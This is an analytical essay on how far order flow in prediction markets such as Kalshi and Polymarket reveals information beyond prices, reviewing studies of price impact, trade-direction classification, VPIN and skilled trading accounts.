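Two Kalshi contracts on who would attend the 2026 Super Bowl show what price impact can and cannot reveal. Fraternity brothers of Jeff Bezos's stepson bought NO on the Bezos contract. That contract opened at 62 cents on February 3, briefly reached 95 cents as takers speculated on YES, then dropped to around 40 cents on February 4 during a surge of NO buying. The contract on the actor Mark Wahlberg opened at about 77 cents and stayed near that level until game day, when traders realised he was not there and the price fell towards zero. Both contracts settled at NO.

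Someone close to Wahlberg presumably knew his plans too, but no wave of early selling lowered the price. Bartlett and O'Hara suggest that some buyers relied on his attendance in 2017, 2019 and 2022. A steady price without one-sided selling therefore did not guarantee that 77 cents was a good estimate.

Makers made money on both contracts. On Wahlberg, 58.9% of takers' volume was in YES, at an average price of 29 cents, and makers earned $1.18 million. On Bezos, takers bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents and lost about $98,000. Makers kept $29,274 of that, so the takers who bought 370,000 NO contracts must have gained about $69,000, or 19 cents each. A NO buyer's gain here equals the YES price at the time of the trade, so most of the NO buying must have come after the price had fallen well below 40 cents. The early trades that carried the fraternity's information must therefore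 have been a small part of the total.

### Why makers keep trading

A maker who sells YES at 50 cents to someone who knows that the event will happen loses 50 cents. If 20% of takers are informed, the average loss from informed trading is 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per contract. To cover that loss from the spread alone, the maker needs a half-spread of 10 cents, such as an ask of 60 cents when the midpoint is 50. Bartlett and O'Hara observed an average half-spread of about 3 cents on Kalshi, enough to cover an informed share of only 6%.

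Spreads widen where informed trading is more likely, but not nearly enough to cover what a market maker can lose to an informed trader. Using only quotes less than five minutes old, Bartlett and O'Hara found that half-spreads were 0.7 to 1.2 cents wider in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. At high prices, no spread would be wide enough. A maker who buys YES when the midpoint is 90 cents can lose 90 cents to someone who knows that the answer is NO, but the half-spread can't exceed 10 cents because prices stop at $1.

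The missing money comes from uninformed takers who pay too much. With this included, makers break even when

s + (1 − α) × σ ≥ α × ℓ

where s is the half-spread, α is the informed share of takers, ℓ is the loss on each contract traded with an informed taker, and σ is the extra gain on each contract traded with anyone else. With α at 20%, ℓ at 50 cents and s at 3 cents, σ must be at least 8.75 cents (3 + 0.8 × 8.75 = 10). The 20% is only an illustration, since the study does not estimate the informed share.

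The study does calculate who paid whom, on the assumption that makers hold every position until settlement. These are takers' total gains and losses in single-name markets, before fees:

| Result | Takers who bought YES | Takers who bought NO | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled at NO | −$18.22m | +$11.97m | +$6.25m |
| Settled at YES | +$8.31m | −$6.65m | −$1.66m |
| All markets | −$9.91m | +$5.32m | +$4.58m |

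For every dollar that YES buyers lost, NO buyers gained about 54 cents and makers kept the other 46. Makers therefore covered their losses to NO buyers with their gains from overpriced YES contracts. But not all the winning takers were informed. Someone who buys NO at random also makes money on average when YES is overpriced, so the $5.32 million is not an estimate of what informed traders earned.

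The assumption that makers hold their positions until settlement seems reasonable. Using Polymarket's records, Bartlett and O'Hara found that makers did so for 92% of their positions in markets that depend on a single event. Makers' average profit also stayed between one and three cents per contract as single-name trading on Kalshi rose from 0.3 million to more than 80 million contracts a month.

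A measure of the information in order flow can still fail in a particular market. In January 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its earnings interview. About three minutes in, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES jumped. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase, and traders who had read them began buying NO. Over the next 40 minutes, takers bought 210,000 NO contracts and 71,000 YES contracts, and the YES price fell from about 90 cents to below 40. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview, although the NO buyers needed only the rules and the live broadcast to make their trades, not inside information.

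The theoretical case against learning from order flow assumes that competition keeps market makers' expected profit at zero. Makers in Kalshi's single-name markets make money on average, which also weakens that case and leaves no reason to assume that the price has absorbed all the information in the flow.

### Which side started the trade

Lambda and VPIN both need the direction of every trade. Kalshi publishes it, but Polymarket's records are harder to interpret. Polymarket's operator matches orders on its own computers, sends out a live public feed of bids, offers and trades, and then settles each trade on Polygon, a public blockchain. The two exchanges disclose different things:

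| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Taker's side | On every trade | In the feed's trade messages and on the blockchain |
| Traders' accounts | Hidden | Visible as blockchain addresses |
| Past bids and offers | Hourly, and missing for most short-lived markets | Only in archives that outsiders record from the live feed |

Records of past quotes have large gaps. Bartlett and O'Hara had usable Kalshi quotes for only about 7% of the trades in their sample. In *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) judged an outside archive of Polymarket's feed to be defective on 36 of 171 days.

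Researchers without direction labels have to guess whether each trade was a purchase or a sale. The simplest method, the tick rule, labels a trade a purchase if its price is higher than the previous trade's and a sale if it is lower. If the price is the same, the rule repeats the previous label. Qin and Yang tested it on 202 million Polymarket trades and found that it was right 49.83% of the time, no better than chance. They explain that many trades in a row often take place at the same price and in the same direction, so one wrong label is repeated for the whole run. Accuracy also varied with price, from about 54% at 3 cents to 45% at 96 cents.

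Dubach's October 2026 study found that the tick rule was right about 70% of the time on two days in April, and did not resolve the difference. Always guessing "purchase" would have been right more often, because about 82% of the trades scored on those days were purchases of either YES or NO. A fairer test averages the rule's accuracy on purchases with its accuracy on sales, so that always guessing "purchase" scores 50%. Dubach compared several rules on the same trades over twelve days. On this measure, the tick rule averaged 77%, and the Lee–Ready rule, which also uses the bid and offer, scored 94%.

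The 59% figure comes from a different test. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, May 2026) used an archive that had saved changes to the order book but not the trade messages. The study treated every drop in the number of waiting contracts as a trade and inferred its direction from the side of the book that had changed. The inferred directions matched those recorded on the blockchain about 59% of the time. The method is weak because waiting contracts also disappear when a maker cancels an order, and an update to the book does not identify the taker.

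The trade messages are a much more reliable source of direction. For the October study, Dubach matched 24.5 million of them to their settlements on the blockchain, and the side and contract agreed every time. On a web page updated later that month, Dubach explained that the 59% applied to directions inferred from waiting orders, while the follow-up checked the labels in the trade messages. Anyone who saves those messages can therefore get reliable trade directions from the public feed, although the archive was missing more than a quarter of settled trades on two of the twelve days.

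### Reading direction from the blockchain

Blockchain records can also give a false picture of order flow. Suppose a taker wants to buy YES at 60 cents and a maker has a waiting order to buy NO at 40 cents. Polymarket collects the combined dollar, creates one contract of each kind and gives one to each trader. Dubach found that between 54% and 74% of settlements each day worked this way. Counting the maker's purchase of NO as a second trade therefore records flow in both directions, even though only the taker chose to trade at that moment.

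The records also have confusing field names. The blockchain has a separate row for each order in a trade, with "maker" and "taker" fields. In the row for the taker's own order, the "maker" field identifies the person who started the trade, and the "taker" field contains the exchange's address. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) interprets this row the same way and warns that adding up all the rows counts each trade twice.

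This raises a doubt about the 59% agreement. Dubach's May study counted a row as a sale if the account in the "maker" field had paid cash. In the row for the taker's own order, that account belongs to the taker, so the rule counts a purchase as a sale. The October study uses the opposite rule for that row. If the May calculation included takers' own rows, which its description suggests, some of the 41% disagreement came from errors in the benchmark rather than in the inferred directions.

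A similar problem may affect the tick-rule result. Qin and Yang removed every row in which the "taker" field held one of two addresses that they say belong to Polymarket's routing system. One of these addresses begins with the same characters as the exchange address in the May study. If it is the same address, they removed takers' own orders and tested the tick rule on the makers' rows. This might help explain why they found 50% accuracy and Dubach found 70%, but checking this would require rerunning the test.

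*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) took trade directions from the blockchain because earlier work had found the feed unreliable. Its directions matched another team's reading of the blockchain on all 7,848 trades that it checked. This agreement rules out many programming mistakes, but it doesn't prove the directions are correct, because both teams could have misread the same field.

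### How errors change the estimates

If a random share e of trades is labeled with the wrong direction, the measured average price movement in the takers' direction shrinks to (1 − 2e) of its true size. With 94% of directions right, 88% of the effect remains. With 59% right, only 18% remains, and with 49.83% right, essentially none does. A researcher could then mistake labeling errors for evidence that trades carry no information.

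Systematic errors can distort estimates more than random ones. In one trade that Dubach examined, a taker bought at 22 cents when the latest recorded bid and offer were 22 and 24. Lee–Ready labelled it a sale because the price was below the midpoint. Such errors always make trading look more expensive. Although the rule was usually right, they raised the estimated average cost by 18% across 16.4 million trades.

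Errors in trade direction can also reverse the result. Over the five minutes after a trade, the midpoint moved a size-weighted average of 0.34 cents in the taker's direction. When the tick rule was used to assign directions to the same trades, the average was 0.19 cents against the taker's assigned direction. These are half the study's figures, which double the movement to match a full spread. The reversal disappeared when Dubach left out trades with identical timestamps, whose true order is unknown.

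### The dispute over lambda on Polymarket

Published estimates of lambda on Polymarket differ in both sign and size. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang (2026) found a positive lambda in the 2024 US presidential election market that fell from 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October. Kyle's model predicts such a fall when noise trading grows, so the fall need not mean that traders had less information.

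Qin and Yang estimated lambda over time for Polymarket as a whole and found that it was negative in most periods from 2022 to 2026. Taken literally, this means the price tended to fall when takers bought YES. They suggest this is because makers behave differently as a contract nears settlement and its price approaches zero or $1. But reversed direction labels would also produce a negative lambda, so the doubt about those labels applies here too.

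Their summary tables do not show whether trades affect prices, because they report absolute values, with annual medians between 0.0003 and 0.0006. Even if trades had no effect, random errors would move the estimates above or below zero, and the median absolute value would still be positive.

In the May study, Dubach calculated lambda twice for the same markets, first with trade directions inferred from the order book and then with directions from the blockchain. The sign of lambda differed between the two versions in 15 of 25 markets in one week and in 13 of 30 the next. In some markets, lambda also varied by orders of magnitude depending on whether prices were sampled every second or every five minutes. The estimates are therefore fragile, and neither version is a safe benchmark because the blockchain directions may be wrong.

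Trade size may explain part of the conflict. When Dubach weighted every trade equally in the October study, the midpoint moved about 2.1 cents against the taker over the next five minutes, but it moved 0.34 cents in the taker's favour when larger trades counted for more. This would fit if small bets were mostly noise and larger ones carried the information. Dubach is more cautious, because the recorded quotes may have been out of date and the price may have moved for unrelated reasons.

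The Kalshi estimates deserve more trust because the exchange labels every trade and Bartlett and O'Hara report the sign of the impact. Polymarket's election market is reasonable evidence that net buying moved the price in the expected direction in one very busy contract. To get a reliable figure for the typical Polymarket contract, someone would need to repeat Qin and Yang's calculation using trade directions from takers' own orders, and publish the estimates with their signs.

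## What order flow reveals beyond the current price

Net buying moves the price, as the estimates of lambda show, but that doesn't mean any information is left over once the price has moved. To find out, a forecaster can take many contracts, note each one's price and recent net order flow, wait for them to settle and fit

outcome = a + b × price + c × net flow

with the outcome coded 1 or 0. If the price already contains what takers knew, c will be zero and the flow won't improve the forecast.

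Suppose that 2,000 contracts all cost 54 cents, half after heavy buying of YES and half after heavy selling. YES then wins 58% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. The price was right on average, but a forecaster who also watched the flow would have improved the Brier score by 0.04² = 0.0016. Luck would rarely produce an eight-point difference with 2,000 contracts (3.6 standard errors), but easily could with 200 (1.1). Most researchers have run tests that differ from this one in small but important ways.

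### One-sided trading on Kalshi

Bartlett and O’Hara came close to it with VPIN, their measure of one-sided trading. They calculated it from recent trades, then checked how much makers gained or lost in the next $500 bucket. Profit depends on the price of each trade, so this test allows for the price. These are some of the results for single-name markets at prices between 30 and 70 cents:

| Recent trading | Average VPIN | Makers' profit per bucket | Buckets with a loss |
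|---|---|---|---|
| Least one-sided fifth | 0.54 | +$41 | 43.1% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.80 | +$46 | 44.8% |
| Most one-sided fifth | 0.90 | −$12 | 51.7% |

When VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading has been, was above 0.94, makers lost $68 per bucket. Takers gain what makers lose, so takers who traded after very one-sided flow did unusually well. In broad-based markets, such as those on share indices, makers earned between $4 and $11 per bucket however one-sided the trading had been.

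VPIN ignores direction, so Bartlett and O'Hara also split the most one-sided fifth by which way the flow had gone:

| Recent flow | Single-name markets settling at YES | Broad-based markets settling at YES |
|---|---|---|
| Towards YES | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Towards NO | 22.0% | 50.2% |

Their explanation is that flow means different things in the two kinds of market. If Bitcoin rises for an hour, takers buy YES on a contract about its closing level, but Bitcoin can fall again before the close. When takers sell YES during an earnings call because nobody has said the required phrase yet, they are responding to evidence that bears directly on the result.

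The evidence for single-name markets is weaker than it first appears. Bartlett and O'Hara give a t-statistic of 12.44 for the 14-point gap, about what results from treating some 6,400 buckets as independent. But all the buckets in one market share an outcome, and the single-name sample contains only 534 markets. When they allowed for shared outcomes in a related regression, the test statistic fell to 2.06 (p = 0.04). The profit test, which also allows for them, has a t-statistic of −2.42.

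The split by direction also doesn't hold the price fixed. If flow towards YES tended to occur at 55 cents and flow towards NO at 45, most of the gap would reflect the price. The profit test avoids this problem, but an outsider can't use it to decide which side to take.

Copying takers when they were buying YES would have been a mistake, because YES still won only 35.9% of the time and anyone who paid more than 36 cents lost money on average. YES was overpriced at every level of VPIN in this sample, where it won between 24% and 30% of the time. That general bias probably explains most of the gap between price and outcome, and order flow adds a smaller correction.

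### Why one-sided markets can forecast worse

Qin and Yang found that Polymarket contracts with more one-sided trading had less accurate prices. They averaged the Brier score, which is higher when prices are less accurate, over the life of each of 1,019 settled markets. An increase of 0.1 in VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading is, went with a Brier score about 0.02 higher. This seems at first to conflict with the idea that one-sided flow carries information.

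Order flow can correctly predict an outcome even when the market's Brier score is poor, because informed traders have the most reason to buy when the price is most wrong. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and some traders learn that the event will happen. They buy YES until the price reaches 90 cents. The order flow was one-sided and correct, but the Brier score will be poor because the squared gap between the price and the outcome was 0.36 at the start.

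Qin and Yang's regression would give the same result if the buyers were mistaken and pushed the price from 40 cents to 90 before the contract settled at NO. It can't distinguish this case from one where the buyers were right, because neither VPIN nor the Brier score measures whether the order flow favoured the side that won.

The difficulty of the questions may also explain the result. A perfectly calibrated contract that stays at 50 cents has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one that stays at 5 cents has an expected score of 0.0475. Qin and Yang controlled for the average price, but only with a linear term, which can't capture scores that are low at both ends of the price range. If uncertain questions attract more one-sided trading, a high VPIN will accompany worse scores even if that trading doesn't make prices less accurate.

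Qin and Yang also had VPIN data for only three of eight categories, with medians of 0.79 for short-term price movements, 0.97 for cryptocurrency and nearly 1 for politics. They treat the coefficient as indicative. Bartlett and O'Hara rejected a version of VPIN with similarly high values because those values barely differed between markets. Bartlett and O'Hara's Kalshi test is therefore better evidence about what order flow reveals, at least for single-name markets at mid-range prices.

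### Large trades

If informed traders bet more, large trades should reveal more than small ones. Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou (2026) found that net buying in large trades predicts later price changes on several platforms, as Bartlett and O'Hara report. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) concludes from this work that large traders are probably better informed or quicker than others, but that a few of them can also set a price that outsiders mistake for broad opinion.

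Later price changes are an easier target than outcomes. Someone who wants 50,000 contracts and buys them in ten pieces will create a series of large purchases followed by price rises, whether or not they know anything. Qin and Yang tested large trades against the final result instead:

| Polymarket trades | Number | On the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| All trades in settled markets | 95.9 million | 50.2% |
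| First large trade, at least $100 | 63,076 | 52.3% |
| First large trade, at least $500 | 33,566 | 51.6% |
| Runs of three or more larger trades in one direction | 4.9 million | 50.2% |
| Runs of five or more | 2.7 million | 50.3% |

The first large trades won slightly more often than average, but this may not show that the traders had information missing from the price. The table doesn't adjust for price, and a purchase at 90 cents should win 90% of the time even if the buyer knows nothing. A mild preference for favourites among early large traders could explain the whole two-point difference.

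The other rows don't fit the theory well either. Trades of at least $500 did worse than the wider group, and long runs of trades in one direction, which Kyle's patient insider would leave, did no better than ordinary trades. Combining every kind of market may have hidden a stronger effect in some of them. The same would have happened on Kalshi if Bartlett and O'Hara had pooled single-name contracts with the far more numerous broad-based ones.

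### The accounts that keep winning

In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (April 2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung looked for skill in the records of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tests each account for skill by comparing its real profit with its profits in 10,000 simulations. Each simulation keeps the events, contracts, prices, sizes and times of the account's trades but randomizes their direction, with all trades on the same event either kept or reversed together. An account counts as skilled if its real profit falls in the top 5% of the simulated profits.

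The test covered only accounts that had traded on at least ten events. Someone who placed equal bets at 50 cents on ten events and won nine would pass, because random directions would do as well only about once in 93 attempts. Eight wins would fail, at about one in 18. An insider who opens an account for a single bet on a secret falls outside the test altogether. The accounts divided as follows:

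| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |
| Other winners ("lucky") | 29.0% |
| Other losers ("unlucky") | 61.4% |
| Significant losers ("unskilled") | 6.4% |

The skilled group contained 54,477 accounts. Together with market makers, it took more than 30% of all gains, and the lucky winners took the rest. Net buying by skilled accounts predicted both the next price change and the final outcome.

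The evidence that some accounts were skilled comes from events that the researchers held back. Of the accounts that counted as skilled on one set of events, 44% did so again on the other set, compared with the 5% or less expected from luck. A parallel test of mutual funds gave about 10%. The 3.14% figure alone doesn't show skill, because the test would have put up to 5% of accounts in the top group even if all of them had traded at random.

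If skilled accounts always passed again and lucky ones did so 5% of the time, a 44% pass rate on the second test would mean that roughly 41% of the original group were skilled (0.41 × 100% + 0.59 × 5% ≈ 44%). The true share is probably higher, because some skilled accounts will fail the second test through bad luck.

Raw profit was a much worse guide. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and that about 60% of lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

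### Whether the sorting is circular

An account makes money on a contract mainly by choosing the side that wins. Researchers who pick out the profitable accounts therefore learn almost nothing from finding that those accounts' trades predicted the outcomes of the same events. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about 55 will get at least eight right by chance, but on average those 55 will get only half of the next ten right.

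Testing the skill labels on held-back events addresses this objection, because luck on one set of events doesn't carry over to another. To show that skilled accounts' flow predicts outcomes, the researchers must likewise label accounts using some events and measure their flow on others. Nechepurenko describes that separation for the labels but not for the flow, so the flow result deserves less confidence than the 44% figure.

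Another result in the same study is circular because of how the accounts were selected. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors found that net buying by suspected insiders strongly predicted the outcome. But one of their criteria for suspecting an account was a profit of at least $1,000 on the only event it traded, which excluded every account that lost money.

The held-back events were also chosen at random, so they came from the same years as the others. A strategy that worked only in the spring of 2025 would have made an account look skilled in both sets. A forecaster needs to know whether accounts that did well last month will do well next month. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found only modest persistence from month to month, and thought that even this might reflect which accounts remained in the sample. The 44% is good evidence that skill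 exists, but it probably overstates how well past results identify the accounts to follow.

### What skilled accounts are good at

Nechepurenko points out that a skilled account might belong to a bettor who is quick with injury news, a weather modeller, someone exploiting price differences between exchanges, or an official with secret information. Sport and politics each made up about 36% of the trading in the study, and cryptocurrency made up 19%. Skills that are profitable in one of these areas may be useless in another, so a single list of skilled accounts is little help in deciding which ones to watch on a particular question.

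Because favourites are slightly underpriced, an account that always bought them might earn steady profits and appear skilled without any special knowledge. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, tested this on 588 million Polymarket trades. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for favourites made 15.1% of the next month's high-price purchases but earned less than other buyers. The equivalent group for longshots made 26.6% of low-price purchases and earned about the same as others. Traders' habits are fairly predictable, but knowing them doesn't help identify the better forecasters.

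How people trade seems to matter more than how often they pick the winning side. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tended to post orders and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that Joshua Della Vedova reached a similar conclusion from 222 million trades. Retail traders chose the winning side 51.3% of the time and still lost money, whereas automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million. Someone who pays 53 cents for contracts that win 51.3% of the time loses an average of 1.7 cents on each. Della Vedova found that more accurate traders weren't more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had adjusted to the news.

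Order flow can mislead because it gives each trade the direction of its taker, the trader who accepts a posted order. Suppose an informed trader posts a bid for YES and a fan who needs cash sells to it. The trade counts as a sale, although the better-informed person bought. If informed traders often wait for others to accept their orders, net order flow will understate what they know and may even point the wrong way. Researchers can count such trades from the informed trader's side with Polymarket's account records, but not with Kalshi's anonymous ones.

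### Whether three per cent is a crowd

Gomez-Cram concludes that markets are accurate because of an informed minority, not the "wisdom of crowds". One reply is that this minority, at 54,477 accounts, is still a crowd. If one person knows about tennis injuries and another about Senate races, the market combines scattered knowledge even when only a few people are informed about each question. Consistent with this, the group of informed traders changed over time in the 18-month forecasting market that Bossaerts and colleagues studied.

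The informed minority's gains come from the majority's losses, as Gomez-Cram acknowledges. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that without those losses, few people would gather information and the price would become less accurate. So although the study is strong evidence against the idea that prices work by averaging everybody's opinion, it gives no reason to think that a market of experts alone would do better.

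Theory doesn't settle whether larger crowds produce better prices. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* sets out the arguments: noise traders can push prices away from the truth, but they also make research worthwhile, and a large crowd may hold knowledge that no small group has.

The available comparisons give conflicting results. Qin and Yang found that markets with wider spreads, which tend to be smaller, had Brier scores that were better by about 0.04 for each extra cent of spread. They suggest that high trading costs deter noise traders and leave niche markets to specialists, but differences in question difficulty could again explain the result. On Kalshi, YES became more overpriced in single-name markets as trading increased, which suggests that the new customers brought more optimism than information.

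A large, unrepresentative crowd doesn't always distort the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines whether Kalshi traders bet according to the politics of where they live. The partisan difference shrank as people traded more and disappeared among those with over 100 trades. When weighted by money, these frequent traders' bets also showed no significant difference by age or sex. Knowing a frequent trader's background therefore would not have helped an observer predict which way they bet.

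### Which venue moves first

Order flow on one exchange can predict that exchange's price simply because its price lags behind other exchanges. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents on Polymarket and 54 on Kalshi. Traders who notice will buy on Kalshi until the gap closes. Their purchases predict the rise in Kalshi's price, but anyone who had checked Polymarket would already have known the more accurate price. A test of what order flow adds should therefore compare it with the most accurate price on any exchange, not just the price on its own.

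Researchers can find the leader by measuring which price moves to close a gap. If Kalshi then rises by four cents and Polymarket falls by one, Kalshi has made 80% of the adjustment. One standard measure gives each venue a weight equal to the other's share of the adjustment:

Polymarket's weight = Kalshi's adjustment / (Kalshi's adjustment + Polymarket's adjustment) = 4/5

A single gap could close this way by chance, so the measure requires many gaps. Qin and Yang used a version of it to compare the YES and NO contracts in 426 Polymarket markets. The median weight was 0.50, so neither contract generally led the other.

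Comparing exchanges requires equivalent contracts and accurate timestamps. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that Kalshi's price stayed close to those of Polymarket, the Betfair exchange and bookmakers, but its trading data covered only Kalshi, so it could not show where the price first changed. Bartlett and O'Hara's results have the same limitation. Some of the information they found in Kalshi's order flow may have been visible elsewhere, although odd contracts such as the one on Jeff Bezos at the Super Bowl have few close substitutes. Sports comparisons must also allow for bookmakers who leave their odds unchanged for a while, because an exchange can appear to lead them just by trading more often.

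### Late movements and closing odds

Bookmakers seldom publish their customers' bets, so outsiders look for information in changes to the odds. Later prices are generally better than earlier ones, both in the sports odds that Whelan studied and, as Bürgi and colleagues found, on Kalshi. This doesn't show that the movement adds anything to the final price. That requires a regression such as

outcome = a + b × closing price + c × (closing price − earlier price)

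If c is positive, prices tend to move too little, so a late rise is a reason to expect more than the closing price implies. If c is negative, prices tend to move too much, and there was weak evidence of this in Polymarket's earnings contracts.

Whether late bets reflect private information depends on how the betting works. With fixed odds, people with private information want to bet before the odds change, so the last movements often reflect public news such as team line-ups. In pooled betting at a racecourse, they have reason to bet late, because others can copy an early bet and reduce the payout.

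Suppose a betting pool holds $1,000, of which $150 is on one horse, and the operator keeps 10%. An insider who knows the horse has a 25% chance of winning plans to bet $50 on it. If the bet arrives at the last moment, a win pays 0.9 × 1,050 / 200 = $4.73 per dollar, for an average return of $1.18. If the bet arrives early and other people follow with $100 on the same horse, a win pays 0.9 × 1,150 / 300 = $3.45, and the average return falls to 86 cents. The insider therefore has a strong reason to wait. The last change in pooled odds may be the most informative, but other bettors see it too late to bet.

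Closing odds also help identify informed bettors. If the closing odds are fair, someone who bets at 2.10 on a team that closes at 1.95 has an expected profit of 2.10/1.95 − 1, or 7.7% of the stake, and has made a good bet whatever the result. Comparing odds this way takes far fewer bets than measuring profits. An even-money bet wins or loses the whole stake, so distinguishing a 2% advantage from luck at two standard errors takes about 10,000 bets. If the gap between the odds taken and the closing odds typically varies by 5% of the stake, about 25 bets are enough.

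Sorting people in this way avoids much of the circularity of sorting them by profit, but a bettor who stakes enough to move the closing odds will look skilled even when wrong.

### Trading costs and delays

The Kalshi results suggest that the information in order flow may not be worth trading on. After the most one-sided fifth of trading, takers in single-name markets gained $12 for every $500 they spent. At 50 cents each, $500 buys 1,000 contracts. Kalshi would have charged $17.50 for that trade under the fee formula it used until April 2025, so the average taker would have lost money after fees.

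The $68 gain at VPIN values above 0.94 would have covered the fee. But Bartlett and O'Hara found that threshold by sorting the same data into finer groups. A newcomer might also do worse than the takers in the sample, because the price may already have moved. The typical effect on Polymarket is smaller still. Dubach's size-weighted estimate of 0.34 cents in the taker's favour over five minutes would not cover even a one-cent spread.

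These costs may be why some information remains in the flow. A forecaster who doesn't trade can ignore them, but the benefit is still small. If one-sided flow justified moving the forecast by seven points in either direction, half the gap that Bartlett and O'Hara found, it would improve the Brier score by about 0.005. Only a fifth of their observations have such one-sided flow, so the average gain would be about 0.001. In closely contested single-name markets, correcting the overpricing of YES improves the score more than that and requires no trading data beyond the price.

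Outsiders can calculate some of these signals while a market is still open. VPIN is one of them on Kalshi, which publishes the taker's side of every trade. Lists of skilled accounts are harder to use. An account's profits are certain only once its contracts settle, and Nechepurenko notes that Gómez-Cram and his co-authors have not published their labels. A determined observer could rebuild the list from Polymarket's public records, but it would be useful only if the accounts' past skill persisted.

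Some traders already seem to be watching these records. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorts 12,355 Polymarket accounts that bet on longshots. In markets on major military events, accounts it classifies as potential insiders bet first, and automated and high-volume accounts followed. The first group earned the highest returns, but the followers took most of the total profit. The Collective thinks the followers may be copying suspicious bets, though both groups could have been responding to the same rumour at different speeds. If the followers are copying, their purchases push the price towards what the first group knew, so someone who checks the order flow later will learn less from it beyond what the price already reflects.

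## When trading misleads

Anyone who copies a large or one-sided bet assumes the first trader knew something. But prices also jump because traders overreact to news, someone is trying to manipulate the price, or one person is on both sides of a trade. These cases can be hard to tell apart at the time, so much of the research looks at how long the new price lasts.

### Reversals after news

Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, followed Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory through three shocks of the 2024 US campaign:

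| Event | Price before | Highest after | Lowest after | Four hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | 61.0¢ | 72.1¢ | 61.0¢ | 63.0¢ |
| Attempt on Trump's life | 60.0¢ | 70.9¢ | 58.2¢ | 70.9¢ |
| Biden's withdrawal | 66.0¢ | 66.5¢ | 62.0¢ | 64.0¢ |

The debate and the shooting each raised the price by about 11 cents. Four hours after the debate began, the price had fallen back by 9 cents, whereas the price after the shooting was still at its peak.

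Tsang and Yang also split price impact into a lasting part and a temporary part. The temporary part was relatively large in the debate, and the lasting part dominated after the shooting. They inferred the direction of each trade with the tick rule, which may do little better than chance on Polymarket, so the split is less certain than the prices.

Another of their measures, which can be calculated without trade directions, divides the variance of half-hourly changes in log-odds by six times the variance of five-minute changes. The ratio is about 1 if successive changes are unrelated, higher if they continue in the same direction and lower if they reverse. It rose to 1.84 in the hour after the shooting, as the price kept climbing, and then fell back towards 1. After the initial jump from the debate, the ratio showed that price changes were clearly reversing.

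A reversal doesn't prove that the first buyers were noise traders. Biden's poor debate helped Trump against Biden, but it also made the Democrats more likely to replace Biden, and the price of a Harris victory began to rise from near zero around then. Traders who considered a replacement only later had a good reason to sell Trump contracts. Newcomers are an unlikely explanation for the reversal, because relatively few new accounts appeared during the debate. Many more appeared after the shooting, when the price held.

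The rise in Trump's price after the shooting lasted at least four hours. Eight days later, just before Biden withdrew, the price was 66 cents. Nearly half of the rise had gone, though there had been plenty of other news by then. Elon Musk's endorsement of Trump 34 minutes after the shooting may have contributed to the rise.

Biden's withdrawal produced heavy trading but little net movement. Tsang and Yang found that buying and selling were unusually balanced, and suggested that traders disagreed about what the news meant. That is plausible, but random errors in classifying trades as buys or sells also make one-sided trading look balanced.

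### Polls and inexperienced traders

*When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examines 952,141 trades on Intrade between the US elections of 2008 and 2012, many of them around Gallup's poll releases, which traders knew would come at 1 p.m. It regresses outcomes on prices. Accurate prices would give a slope of 1, and a higher slope means that prices were too close to the middle, as in the favourite-longshot bias.

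| Time of trade | Slope |
|---|---|
| Outside the four hours below | 1.24 |
| 11 a.m. to noon on release days | 1.33 |
| Noon to 1 p.m. | 1.34 |
| 1 to 2 p.m., just after the release | 1.37 |
| 2 to 3 p.m. | 1.31 |

The study concludes that polls attract inexperienced traders, who make prices less accurate for about an hour until experienced traders arrive. Traders active between 2 and 3 p.m. had made about 1,600 more previous trades than usual, which suggests that experienced traders did arrive late.

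The case against the poll itself is weaker, because most of the rise in the slope came before the release. The clearest sign of inexperience also came before it, between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., when traders had made over 1,000 fewer previous trades than usual. In the hour after the release, the shortfall was not statistically significant. With controls for time of day and other patterns, the extra slope in that hour shrinks from 0.14 to 0.05. The trades also depended on a limited number of election results, so there are far fewer independent observations than trades.

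Traders seem to handle some news very well. The same study cites Croxson and Reade, who found that betting prices adjusted almost instantly and accurately after football goals. A poll is harder to interpret than a goal, whose effect on the score is obvious.

### Why busy markets can be slow

Busier markets are not always more accurate, although heavy trading should correct errors quickly. In *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?*, Tetlock (2007) studied TradeSports, an exchange whose contracts mostly covered single matches and daily share indices. A program recorded prices and waiting orders about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006, and Tetlock compared markets by spread, number of waiting orders and volume. The more liquid markets were no more accurate, and some were less so. Their prices were no better calibrated and were worse at separating likely events from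 unlikely ones.

Tetlock attributes this to some people leaving orders open without thinking about who might accept them. Suppose a team scores and its chance of winning rises to 70%, but old offers to sell YES at 55 cents are still open. Fast traders buy at 55 cents until those offers run out, so the more offers there are, the longer the price stays too low.

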